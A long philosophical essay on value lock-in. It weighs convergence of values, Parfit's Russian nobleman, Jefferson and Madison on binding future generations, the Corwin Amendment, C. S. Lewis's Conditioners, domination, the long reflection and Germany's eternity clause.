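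An anti-realist may want her own reflective values to guide the future. If other people would reach those values through reflection, leaving the future open should give her what she wants. But if reflection would lead them in many different directions, she could lose most of what she cares about, even if nobody ever lied to them or threatened them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge, and they don't think present agreement is much evidence of convergence. People with very different aims all want health and wealth, because these are useful for almost anything. That agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty of both. Similarly, two walkers who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever way they go, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon church gave up polygamy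 in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

They think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true, though still far from certain. The correct view might seem weird to most people, who might then learn it without caring enough to act on it. If believing something is wrong always gives people some motivation to avoid it, they might prefer not to learn what is wrong, just as many of us already dislike hearing how much we ought to give to charity.

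If anti-realism is true, the values people end up with will be closer to what they already want, but there is less reason to expect everyone to end up with the same ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians. The two must still agree on which experiences are best, including many no human has ever had, and on which kinds of brain or machine would produce them most efficiently. Shared human preferences are too vague to settle this. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what each utilitarian values. If so, even a small disagreement could make one utilitarian's ideal future nearly worthless to the other.

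Some anti-realists are more hopeful that moral views will converge. Birds, bats and insects evolved wings separately because they faced similar problems, and perhaps beings who live in societies and think about how to live will also arrive at similar moral views. When people reflect, they often reach conclusions they could have defended to their earlier selves. They also tend to move towards the views of intelligent people who have thought about a question for longer. None of this requires moral facts that exist independently of what anyone values.

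This may well be right about rules for living together. If one society wanted only paperclips and another wanted only staples, both would probably prohibit theft because it would interfere with making either, but they would still disagree about what to make. Wings are similar because air is much the same everywhere, and it isn't obvious that anything constrains people's ultimate aims in the same way. The evidence from human reflection also comes mostly from people who share much of their culture and have talked to one another. It makes some convergence among humans plausible, but gives much weaker support for convergence on everything that matters.

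If reflection leads people to the same values, whether or not moral realism is true, lock-in is an unwise risk because it would fix a view that its own supporters might later have abandoned. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that after an early lock-in, later people might be unable to create a very good future even if nearly all of them wanted to.

If people's values would diverge, the anti-realist argument becomes much more tempting. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that someone who was sure of this divergence would have a reason to seek personal power, though there may be other reasons against it. In their example, someone has a billionth of the world's power and expects the future to be a hundred-millionth as good as it would be if she controlled everything. By devoting her life to gaining power, she might increase her share a hundredfold and raise the future's value to a millionth. If people's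 values would broadly converge, she could expect the future to be much better, perhaps a tenth as good as possible if humanity survives. Raising the chance of survival by one in 100,000 would then be worth 0.1 × 0.00001, also a millionth, and they think she could do better than that. They conclude that people should act mainly on the assumption that convergence is possible.

They make an exception for anyone who could multiply their power enormously. Unfortunately, this includes the people who might be able to lock in their values. A dictator close to permanent control has far more to gain than a private citizen, so the calculation will not dissuade him.

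The possibility of trade is a better reason for restraint, because trade can help people even if their values never converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want an ordinary, pleasant utopia, while a minority wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

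Suppose that people would divide into ten groups with equal resources, and that one group holds the values a particular woman would have after reflection. That group gets 10 percent of what it wants without trade and 70 percent with trade. Suppose also that she is 60 percent confident that her present view is the one she would hold after reflection, and that any other locked-in view would be worthless to her. Locking in her present view is then worth 60 percent in expectation, which is much better than an open future without trade and somewhat worse than one with it.

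The 70 percent figure may be too optimistic. Groups that want to use all available resources for incompatible purposes may have little to offer each other. Threats could also make things worse. For example, a group indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who care about animals hand over some of their resources. Whether an anti-realist should trust an open future therefore depends partly on whether its institutions could prevent such extortion.

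### A young man who fears his later self

The same problem can arise within one person's life. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard him as having ceased to exist.

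Years later, he asks her to revoke the document. He says he can release her from the promise because she made it to him. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel that he can't, because she made it to the young man she married, and this middle-aged cynic is only that man's later self.

Parfit supports this reaction with the view that a person's survival is like a nation's. It consists of connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, which can be stronger or weaker. When the connections between two parts of a life are weak enough, it can be more accurate to speak of two successive selves. Parfit says this makes the wife's reaction more plausible, but he doesn't claim that it proves her right.

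Parfit contrasts the Russian with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The friend can refuse without thinking that the smoker has become someone else, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. Parfit says the same of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens' song even though it lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his pleas until the ship is out of danger.

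The crew's decision is easy because they are protecting Ulysses's settled judgement from a temporary disturbance. He has told them exactly what will go wrong with him, and he will agree with his original order again once the song has stopped. The Russian's wife can't count on her husband returning to his earlier view. He is sober and calm, and he may hold his new opinion for the rest of his life, so if she refuses him, she is siding with his earlier settled judgement against his later one.

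In *Parfit and the Russians*, Simon Beck (1989) argues that Parfit's view of persons doesn't support the wife. Parfit finds it plausible that a person can bind only their present self by a promise. But if the landowner is a different self from the young socialist, the young man has tried to sign away someone else's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed too over twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by her own promise. Beck adds that if her first husband has ceased to exist, she may now be his widow, and so unable to consent to anything as his wife.

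The point about the inheritance is the most damaging to any defence of lock-in based on this case. The more the older man differs from the young one, the more reason the young man has to fear him, but the less right he has to decide for him. If they are still much the same person, the older man can release his wife from her promise. Beck notes that some connections would survive the loss of the young man's ideals, so she might still owe him something, while her husband might still have some right to release her. He admits that it is unclear whether these cancel out.

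Many readers will still want her to refuse, but this may be because they think the peasants should have the land. Suppose instead that a hard-hearted young aristocrat fears that age will make him generous. He signs a document that prevents him from giving any land away, and asks his wife to hold him to it. Like the socialist, he fears that his values will change and tries to guard against it. Yet if he later came to care about the peasants, few people would want his wife to hold him to the document. If the authority of the earlier self explained our reaction to Parfit's case, we should react the same way to this one.

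It also matters why the Russian changes his mind. He might grow fond of fine horses and forget the peasants because it is convenient. Or he might see a neighbour give an estate to peasants who lose it to moneylenders within five years, and decide to protect his own tenants in another way. The young man would have reason to resist the first change and welcome the second. But he asks his wife to refuse whatever reasons he later gives, so she would have to refuse him in either case.

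He could have asked her for a more sensible promise, to refuse if he talked only about his own comfort but to consent if he convinced her that keeping the land would be better for the peasants. The document already allows him to revoke it with her consent, so he wouldn't need to rewrite it. She would have to use her judgement and could make mistakes, but his ideals would have some protection and could still change in response to what he learned.

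### Choosing for selves with different values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew asks how a person should make decisions when her values will change. He proposes that she judge each option by a weighted average of how good it is according to her past, present and future selves. He allows people considerable freedom in setting the weights.

The table applies this method to the Russian, with invented numbers and leaving out his past selves.

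| Choice | By the young man's values | By the older man's values |
|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 10 | 2 |
| Keep the land | 0 | 8 |

If the young man's values have weight w and the older man's have weight 1 − w, giving the land away is worth 10w + 2(1 − w), and keeping it is worth 8(1 − w). Giving it away is better when w is above 0.375, as it is when the two selves count equally. But if he weights them by how long they will last, with five years for the young man and forty for the older one, w is about 0.11 and he should keep the land.

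So he can justify giving the land away without claiming that only his present values matter. The anti-realist argument for lock-in does assume this about the speaker's present values, and so gives later ones no weight of their own. But anti-realists don't have to assume it. They can care about satisfying values they don't yet hold, just as parents save money for a child whose interests they can't predict.

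Pettigrew's method can favour options that stop a person's values from changing, though, because the future selves it counts towards an option are the ones she would have if she chose it. Suppose the Russian could take a drug that kept him a socialist for life. Both his younger and older selves would then value giving the land away at 10, and the average would be 10 whatever the weights. The method would favour the drug over every other option in the example, because the drug would prevent him from becoming someone who objects. If we find this troubling, we need a reason that isn't simply about satisfying the values people end up with. One is that the drug would keep him a socialist even if he came across excellent grounds for changing his mind.

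In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard asks how people can have a reason to acquire new values. Her examples include a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which she doesn't much enjoy yet. If the student went entirely by her present tastes, she would listen to something else. She may motivate herself with small incentives, such as a good grade, but she knows that these aren't the purpose of the class. She has a vague idea that the music is worth loving and expects to understand why only later.

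Callard argues that this is a rational way to change. The student treats her present appreciation as defective and takes her standard from the person she is trying to become. Callard's account contradicts the second premise of the anti-realist argument, that people can judge a change only by what they value at the start.

A society can be in the student's position. Many people suspect they ought to care more about wild animals but have little idea what caring properly would involve. If their society locked in its present values, it would preserve both this vague concern and the widespread indifference, and nobody would find out how the concern might have developed.

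A defender of lock-in could reply that people also aspire to join cults. A recruit may dimly sense that the leader understands something important and hope to see it too. An anti-realist can't say that the student is approaching a moral truth and the recruit isn't, but she can point out that the student still hears other music and can drop the class, while the cult may cut the recruit off from his friends and punish him for leaving. If the student comes to love the music under those conditions, the student's later approval is some evidence that the change was a good fit. The recruit's approval is much weaker evidence, because the cult would probably have obtained it whether or not the change suited him.

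### When a whole society binds itself

Ulysses knew in advance what the danger was, and he gave up control only until he had sailed past the Sirens. A society may occasionally be able to do something similar. If its members know that people panic in wartime, they can agree in peacetime to require a long delay before certain punishments are carried out. They have identified a specific way their judgement fails, and most of them will probably be glad of the delay when the panic is over.

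Someone who wants to lock in a whole moral view usually knows much less about what she is guarding against. She may expect people in a thousand years to disagree with her, but they could disagree because they have learned from experience, as the Russian did from his neighbour. She would need some reason to think the cause will instead be something like the Sirens' song, such as propaganda or addiction. She can't have such a reason for every change that might happen over thousands of years, and a lock-in would block them all.

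The scope of the restraint also matters. Ulysses had his hands tied for an afternoon but kept his opinions. Even the Russian risked only his land, and he remained free to argue that he had been foolish. A society that locks in its values also gives up the ability to decide later that the restraint was a mistake, and most of the people bound by it never agreed to it.

Both men also relied on somebody who could see the situation differently. The sailors had wax in their ears and could steer while Ulysses raved. The Russian's wife hadn't inherited an estate, so she was less likely to be swayed by the pleasures of owning one, and she could still have released him from his commitment if his reasons were good. A whole society has no such outsider to rely on. Once it has locked in a moral view, its own officials would have to decide whether the danger had passed, and they would judge by the view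 that the lock-in was meant to protect.

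## Whether one generation may bind the next

Unlike Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, people born after a lock-in would not have chosen to be bound. They could ask who had the right to choose for them, even if the values were good. Writers argued about this in the 1780s and 1790s, when the Americans and the French were designing new governments and Germans were debating whether Lutheran clergy should have to swear loyalty to a fixed creed.

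### Kant on a creed fixed for ever

Immanuel Kant discussed the creeds in *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). By enlightenment he meant learning to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He asked whether a synod could bind its clergy by oath to an unalterable creed, and so keep them, and the people they taught, under supervision for ever. He thought such a contract would be void even if the highest authorities confirmed it in solemn treaties. His argument runs roughly like this:

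1. Human beings are meant to make progress by extending their knowledge and correcting their errors.
2. If nobody may publicly doubt a creed, the next age can't make progress in anything the creed covers.
3. A law is legitimate only if a people could have imposed it on itself.
4. A people could not impose on itself a law that permanently closed off its own progress.
5. A monarch's authority consists in uniting the will of the people, so he can't decide for them what they may not decide for themselves.

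Nobody, then, can make a perpetual creed, and later generations may reject one as unauthorised.

Kant's one exception was that a people could accept a fixed creed for a short, definite period, to keep order while they waited for something better, as long as everyone remained free to publish criticisms of it. Once enough people agreed on an improvement, they could ask the ruler to protect congregations that adopted it, while others kept the old creed. Kant would not allow a ban on public doubt to last even one lifetime.

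Kant did not object to creeds as such. He thought a clergyman should teach his church's doctrines in the pulpit, because the church appointed him on that condition, but was free to criticise them in print. He also said that doctrines the clergyman doubts may contain hidden truth. His argument therefore applies to locking in a true view as well as a false one.

Many readers will reject the first premise because they don't believe that human beings are meant for anything. The argument would probably still work with the weaker claim that everyone has a strong interest in being able to discover their mistakes and that nobody else may give this up for them.

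The fourth premise is harder to defend. It isn't obvious why a nation of devout believers couldn't vote unanimously to end all discussion of their faith. Kant's best answer is that a law has authority over people because they could will it, and a law against reconsidering stops them from judging whether they still could. This won't persuade a believer who thinks the creed's authority comes from God rather than the people.

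The argument is also stronger against fixing beliefs than against fixing laws. Suppose a country permanently outlawed slavery but let anyone publish arguments for slavery. People could keep learning, though they couldn't act on everything they concluded. Kant would probably still have objected, since he expected criticism to lead to reform eventually, but his second premise doesn't rule out such a law.

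### Jefferson's nineteen years

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, the American minister in Paris, argued that laws and constitutions should expire. His letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from a claim he considered self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use property and take what it produces without owning it. When a man dies, Jefferson argued, his land goes back to society, and his children inherit it only because the law gives it to them. He therefore can't burden it with debts that outlast him. If he could, he might use up what the land would produce for several generations, and the land would belong to the dead.

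Jefferson thought a whole generation had no more right to bind the next than one man had to bind his heirs. A court can make an heir pay his father's debts because both live under the same laws, but no shared law governs two successive generations. He concluded that they relate to each other as independent nations do.

To work out how long a generation's decisions should last, Thomas Jefferson first imagined that everyone turned 21 on the same day and died together 34 years later, so that they could borrow money for 34 years at age 21 but for only one year at 54. Since people actually come of age and die every day, he then used mortality tables by the French naturalist Buffon to calculate how long it would take for half of the adults alive at any given time to die. The answer was 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire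 after that, and that anyone who enforced one for longer would be doing so by force, without any right to do so.

In one of Jefferson's examples, Louis XV and his generation borrow money from the bankers of Genoa, spend it on food and drink, and promise that after 19 years France will pay 12⅝ percent interest for ever. (That is what 5 percent becomes if unpaid interest accumulates for 19 years, since 0.05 × 1.05¹⁹ ≈ 0.126.) Jefferson thought the next generation would owe the bankers nothing.

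Jefferson expected people to reply that later generations can always repeal a law they dislike. But he thought a majority might want a law gone and still fail to remove it, because representation was unequal, factions captured assemblies, and bribery corrupted them. If a law expires, its supporters have to organise to keep it, instead of its opponents having to organise to end it. More generally, a rule can bind people even when they have every legal right to change it.

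Jefferson's figure of 19 years doesn't fit his principle very well. In Buffon's imaginary society, 18,675 people turn 21 each year. A year after a law passes, about 5 percent of adults have had no say in it, and just before it expires the share is nearly half. If nobody may bind people who took no part in a decision, the law never bound these adults. Jefferson has to assume that a majority may decide for everyone else, including people who were children at the time.

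### Madison's reply

Madison's answer of February 1790, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, starts from a similar worry about why a majority may bind a minority. He thought it could do so only because everyone had assented to an earlier agreement. People born later are parties to that agreement only if their failure to object counts as tacit assent. Otherwise, whenever someone came of age, a society would need a new unanimous vote or that person's explicit agreement. But if tacit assent can bind a 22-year-old to a law passed two years ago, it may also bind a whole generation to a law passed fifty years ago.

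Madison also disputed Jefferson's premise about the earth. The living may own it in its natural state, but the dead improved it, and people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A debt that pays for defeating an invader benefits people who aren't yet born, and Madison thought the American public debt was mainly for the benefit of posterity. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts. His test was that a generation should not leave its successors owing more than it had given them, though he admitted that few national debts would pass.

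Madison also had practical objections. If a constitution lapsed before people agreed on a new one, the country would have no government. Frequent revision would encourage factions and deprive the government of the respect that comes with age. If ordinary laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse too, so property would lose value as the expiry date approached and shrewd speculators would profit at other people's expense. He still liked Jefferson's principle as "a salutary curb" on unjust burdens, and said he would be glad to see Congress adopt it.

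Madison is persuasive about ordinary laws and loans, but his arguments don't support permanent ones. If one generation builds a harbour worth 100, the next may owe up to 100, and the debt ends once it has paid. The obligation to live under a locked-in moral view would never end. Madison also infers assent from the absence of "positive dissent", which makes sense only if people could have dissented.

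### Burke and Paine

Edmund Burke argued in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) that a state is a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born, because its aims take many generations to achieve. He denied that it is like a partnership to trade in pepper and coffee, which the partners can dissolve when they please. He also defended prescription, the legal doctrine that someone who has held property for long enough has a right to it.

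After the revolution of 1688, Parliament made a declaration submitting the English people and their descendants to William and Mary for ever. Burke cited this declaration, and Thomas Paine attacked it in *Rights of Man* (1791). Parliament could act for the people who had elected it, he argued, but no generation owns the next one, just as "man has no property in man". He pointed out that in England neither a parent nor Parliament could control the personal freedom of anyone over 21, so it was absurd to think that Parliament could control people not yet born.

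Paine accepted that old laws can still be binding, because the living could repeal them and their not doing so "passes for consent". Legislators who claim that nobody can ever repeal a law cannot defend it this way.

Burke is right that some aims take longer than a lifetime, and people who start a cathedral or a science need successors who will carry on the work. But he also counts the unborn as partners in society, and someone who settles every question before they are born isn't treating them as partners. His appeal to prescription doesn't justify locking in a moral view either, because it protects whatever is old, whether or not it deserves to last.

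### How long constitutions last

Jefferson's limit of 19 years is close to the typical lifespan of a constitution. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton identified 792 new constitutional systems in independent states between 1789 and 2006. They estimated that half end within 18 years and that only 19 percent reach 50. About 7 percent end within two years. In their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the age by which half have ended is 19 years.

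This doesn't vindicate him, because Elkins and colleagues attribute the end of most constitutions to wars, crises and ambitious leaders rather than to a new generation's calm reconsideration. In 1937, for example, President Getúlio Vargas of Brazil abolished a three-year-old constitution that would have stopped him from being re-elected. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions from 1844 onwards and, according to the same study, stayed authoritarian throughout. Frequent replacement can therefore leave the living with no more control than before.

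Forbidding change seems to be a poor way to make a constitution last. Bolivia's 1828 constitution banned amendments until 1838, but the country had a new constitution by 1831. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when they are easier to amend. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, and that Ginsburg and Melton think Norway's has survived mainly because it is easy to change. But these constitutions depended on human officials and soldiers, who could change their minds. An institution staffed by AI systems that reliably obeyed its founders might not need to be flexible to survive.

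### The Corwin Amendment

Evan Williams used the Corwin Amendment of 1861 as a warning against making present values permanent. By the time Congress voted on it, seven slave states had seceded. Its supporters hoped to keep the other eight in the Union and perhaps win back some of the seven. The House approved it on 28 February by 133 votes to 65, and the Senate followed a few days later by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds it needed.

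The text forbade any amendment that would let Congress abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of people "held to labor or service" under state law. It never used the word "slavery". Most politicians, including Abraham Lincoln, thought Congress already had no power over slavery inside the states, so the clause would have changed little in 1861. Its purpose was to stop later Americans from giving Congress that power by amendment. Lincoln said in his first inaugural address that he had no objection to making the protection "express and irrevocable". States could still have abolished slavery themselves, as the northern ones had done.

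There were then 34 states, so 26 had to ratify the amendment. War broke out in April, and only a handful of states ever ratified it, including Kentucky, Ohio and Rhode Island. Ohio later withdrew its approval. In 1865 the states instead ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery throughout the country.

The clause probably could not have bound anyone for ever. It barred amendments that gave Congress power over slavery, but arguably not an amendment that abolished slavery directly. It also did not expressly forbid its own repeal, so opponents might have repealed it with one amendment and abolished slavery with a second. Defenders of slavery would have called this a trick, and the courts would have had to decide. Roger Taney, who had written the Supreme Court's proslavery *Dred Scott* decision four years earlier, was still chief justice.

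If three quarters of the states had wanted to end slavery, they would probably have found a way round the clause or ignored it. But the clause could still have done great harm, because slaveholders could have told every reformer that even abolition by constitutional amendment was illegal. That would have made it harder to gather the necessary majority and made peaceful abolition look like revolution. The harm would have fallen mostly on the nearly four million people then enslaved, and on their children. None of them had a vote, so the clause would have been illegitimate even if it had lasted only a year.

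For the same reason, the Corwin Amendment proves less about permanence than it first seems to. If the abolitionists had added a clause in 1865 forbidding any later amendment from restoring slavery, hardly anyone would find it repugnant. This suggests that much of our reaction to the Corwin Amendment is to slavery. The case shows that a large, lawful majority can vote to make something atrocious permanent, but not that it is always wrong to make something good permanent.

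However, a clause making the whole Thirteenth Amendment unalterable would have made permanent both its ban on slavery and its exception permitting forced labour as a punishment for crime. After the Civil War, southern states used similar rules to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to mines and plantations. Since 2018, voters in several states, including Colorado and Nebraska, have removed such exceptions from their own constitutions. A more careful clause could have let people strengthen the ban but not weaken it, but its drafters would have needed to suspect that the ban was incomplete.

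### Power over what later people value

The Corwin Amendment would have limited what later Americans could do while leaving them free to disapprove of it. C. S. Lewis, the novelist and literary critic, considered a more complete form of control in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. For example, people who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry those who don't, and people who use contraception decide who will be born.

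Every generation has some power over its successors, and in the past those successors could resist it by rejecting what they inherited. C. S. Lewis thought they would lose this ability if one generation learned to make its descendants whatever it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education. Later people might have far better machines, but their predecessors would already have decided how they would use them. He added that only a few hundred planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would hold this power, and they would rule over the billions of people who came after them.

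He contrasted this with older kinds of moral education, in which teachers passed on a morality they believed applied to them too. The Conditioners would choose what other people's consciences told them, so they couldn't appeal to conscience themselves and would end up following their own impulses. This part of his argument is weaker, because religious planners might sincerely believe they were obeying God when they designed people to share their faith. But the main point still applies to them, because even if they were wise and kind, they would be making a choice for billions of people who could never revisit it.

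### Approval that somebody arranged in advance

If the planners succeeded in designing later generations to approve of their plans, nobody would complain. MacAskill imagines a dictatorship like this, where the rulers have designed their subjects to approve of them. In his Forethought essay, he predicts that most new beings after AGI will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, so beings designed to approve of their situation could be common even without a dictator.

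A defender of lock-in could say that people designed in this way consent, because they have thought about their values, like them, and would refuse to change them. Pointing out that their approval has a cause doesn't refute this, since everyone's approval of their own values has a cause. A woman brought up by Quakers may be a pacifist largely because of her parents, but we don't usually dismiss her opinion for that reason.

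A better reply is that their approval, like the cult recruit's, is weak evidence if they would have approved of any arrangement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 percent of people raised in a good society approve of it as adults, and 50 percent of people raised in a bad one do. If you think a society is equally likely to be good or bad, and a randomly chosen adult says she approves of it, you should become 64 percent confident that it is good (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5)). But if designers can make everyone approve of any society, you should stay at 50 percent, even if a billion more people agree with her.

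Consent also gives permission. A surgeon may operate on a patient because she has agreed to it. If he had first drugged her so that she would agree to anything, her agreement would give him no permission, even if she needed the operation. Designers who make people approve of them seem to get no permission from that approval either.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the patient had a will of her own before she took the drug, while a designed person never had an earlier will to override. She also can't complain that she would have been better off without her designers, since she wouldn't exist without them. But a slaveholder who encouraged enslaved people to have children could have said the same about each child, who had never been free and might not have existed without his plans. He still wronged the child by treating her as his property once she was born. A designed person may have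 a similar complaint against those who keep her from ever reconsidering the values they chose for her, even if they have made sure she won't voice it.

Her approval does matter in other ways. If she is content, it would be wrong for outsiders to remake her by force, however she came to be that way. Some kinds of design also seem harmless. Parents already try to raise children who are patient and dislike cruelty, and few people would object to a more reliable method. Design is more suspect when the chosen trait protects the designers' own authority or stops the child from judging their opinions.

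### Influence and domination

Eric Schliesser objects that MacAskill's movement acts as humanity's legislator without anyone's authority, and his objection applies even to people who oppose lock-in. He is criticising MacAskill's hope of removing the risk of lock-in altogether, partly so that nobody feels pressure to lock in their own values first. Schliesser doesn't doubt MacAskill's good intentions. His worry draws on the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks that people's basic interest is in not having to serve ends they find repugnant, and that this matters more than being able to choose their own. Schliesser expects longtermists to promote some ends that people find repugnant, such as human enhancement, and thinks the people they ignore will resist.

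The obvious reply is that nobody can avoid shaping the future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, point out that institutions affect both what happens later and which institutions later people have. The American constitution still limits what Americans can decide, and many former colonies still struggle with institutions the colonisers left behind. A government that never thinks about the year 2500 will still influence it, probably carelessly.

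This is a good reply to anyone who thinks we should leave the future alone, but it doesn't show that every kind of influence is acceptable. Parents can't help influencing their children, but that doesn't entitle them to choose whom their children marry. Schliesser can accept that influence is unavoidable and still ask which kinds need permission.

On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, roughly, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices without having to answer to her. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never gives an order, because he could give one whenever he liked. The dead can't answer to anyone. If they leave behind an arrangement that controls the living and that the living can't end, it dominates the living in much the same way, however good the intentions of the dead were.

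The table applies this idea to six things that one generation might do to the next.

| What the earlier generation does | Can later people judge it for themselves? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches children that slavery is wrong | Yes, if they can also hear objections | Yes |
| Borrows money to build a harbour | Yes | Yes, once they have repaid the loan |
| Requires a two-thirds vote to change a law | Yes | Yes, if enough of them agree |
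| Floods a valley to make a reservoir | Yes | Perhaps never |
| Forbids any change to a law but allows criticism | Yes | Not lawfully |
| Designs people who cannot doubt the law | No | No |

An irreversible act can affect later generations without dominating them. If one generation floods a valley to make a reservoir, later generations lose the valley and may have good reason to be angry about it, but they can still decide for themselves what to do with the reservoir.

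The two-thirds rule is closer to the line between influence and domination. If 60 percent of people want to change the law, the rule stops them, so a dead majority has helped a living minority to win. But some living people still want the law, and once two-thirds want to change it, they can. An unalterable law stays in force even if everyone alive wants to repeal it. It then serves no living person's judgement, and this seems the clearest case of influence becoming domination. Designing people who cannot doubt the law is worse, because they can't even discover that they have a reason to repeal it.

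Some cases on both sides of this line will be disputed. A law that can be changed only with 99 percent of the vote may in practice be little different from an unalterable one, because a few people can block everyone else for centuries. A school that never mentions objections to its teaching may leave children almost as unable to judge that teaching as if somebody had designed them to agree. Later generations' freedom in such cases depends on whether they can leave the school, read other books and organise against the law.

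People who only want to prevent a lock-in mostly don't need permission from future generations. Someone who stops a kidnapping doesn't need the victim's permission first, and a movement that stopped a dictator from fixing everyone's values wouldn't need the permission of people in the year 3000. The kidnapper loses only the freedom to take away somebody else's freedom. But the rescuer would need the victim's permission to keep her in his own house afterwards for her safety. Schliesser's objection is strongest against a movement that goes on to decide which values are open-minded enough to survive.

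## Whether to lock in only the conditions for revising values

Most critics of lock-in still favour procedural lock-in, which makes permanent only the conditions for debating and revising values. They want later people to be free to change their minds, and they know that people can lose this freedom.

MacAskill calls the difficulty behind this proposal the lock-in paradox. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes a passage from his book saying that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. If they locked in nothing, he thinks, the ideologies that built the strongest armies and tried to eliminate their competitors would eventually suppress all the others.

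Locking in the conditions for revising values is consistent with wanting values to stay open to revision. A village that wants its common to stay open to everyone has to stop people from fencing it off. The hard part is deciding how much to lock in and who should enforce it.

Finnveden and colleagues favour a kind of institution whose aims could change through elections or moral reflection, but not through bribes, coups or the gradual drift of officials' opinions. They point out that building such an institution might take some of the same methods as locking in particular values. Officials who will never ignore an election result are useful to a democracy, but anyone who can make such officials could probably also make officials who will never disobey a dictator.

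They also think people could do this gradually, perhaps without locking in their values on any particular day. A society might first make itself safe from war and collapse, then reflect for hundreds of years, becoming more confident in its values and less likely to abandon them.

### The long reflection

The most ambitious version of this idea is the long reflection, a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before doing anything irreversible. The EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years.

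In interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill describes the long reflection as perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, with far better knowledge and technology than ours, while putting off the settlement of other stars. He compares this to thinking about your values before you choose a career. For a civilisation that could last a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life.

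MacAskill wants people to lock in as little as possible during this time. They would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as knowing more, having more time and being better at empathy, and not to one method of moral inquiry. AI systems could supply arguments, but people would make the judgements, or hand them over only gradually. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it, although he is sympathetic to moral realism.

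The version in his book has more rules. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post from 2022, societies would try different ways of living, and people could move between them fairly freely. Rules would forbid people in power to lie or brainwash, and international rules might stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. So even a plan to lock in very little seems to need laws about speech, migration and population.

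Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could reach such a period without first making the decisions it is meant to examine. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government, and people might have to enhance their minds to reflect well enough. People would want to think carefully about both choices, and both might be impossible to undo.

He also doubts that it would last. About 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for descendants more distant from them than we are from the builders of the pyramids, and any group that broke the agreement and reached the rest of the galaxy first might gain enormously. If there were a 1 percent chance each decade that somebody broke the agreement, a century-long reflection would have a 90 percent chance of lasting to the end, but a 10,000-year reflection would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

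Stocker's objections are convincing against a plan to make humanity safe first and do all the philosophy afterwards. They don't rule out postponing irreversible decisions that can wait. For example, two governments may need to agree on nuclear weapons this year, but they don't need to decide yet who will own other galaxies.

People who plan to reflect on their values later still need to prevent disasters now. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, points out that if careful and compassionate thinkers end up in control, people will already have avoided most of the worst futures. The main danger is that things go wrong before that happens.

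### Germany's eternity clause

Nobody has tried a long reflection, but Germany has spent more than seventy-five years trying to make the basic conditions of democratic politics permanent. Its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, allows amendments if two thirds of the Bundestag, the elected parliament, and two thirds of the Bundesrat, which represents the states, agree. Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, makes three exceptions. No amendment may affect:

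- the division of the country into states;
- the states' participation, in principle, in making laws;
- the principles in Articles 1 and 20.

Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable and requires every branch of government to respect basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, in which all public authority comes from the people and the government must obey the law.

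The drafters of the Basic Law had seen Hitler use the previous constitution to destroy democracy. The Weimar constitution of 1919 let a two-thirds majority change almost anything in it. In March 1933 the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was hardly free, since the police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber. A clause in the constitution would not have stopped the Nazis, but the drafters hoped at least to prevent a future dictator from claiming that the law was on his side. This matters because many judges and officials who would resist a coup will carry out an order they believe is legal.

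The clause permits many changes. Germans have passed more than sixty laws amending the Basic Law, including one that created an army and one that restricted the right to asylum. The clause protects the division of the country into states but not any particular state, so three of them were able to merge into Baden-Württemberg in 1952.

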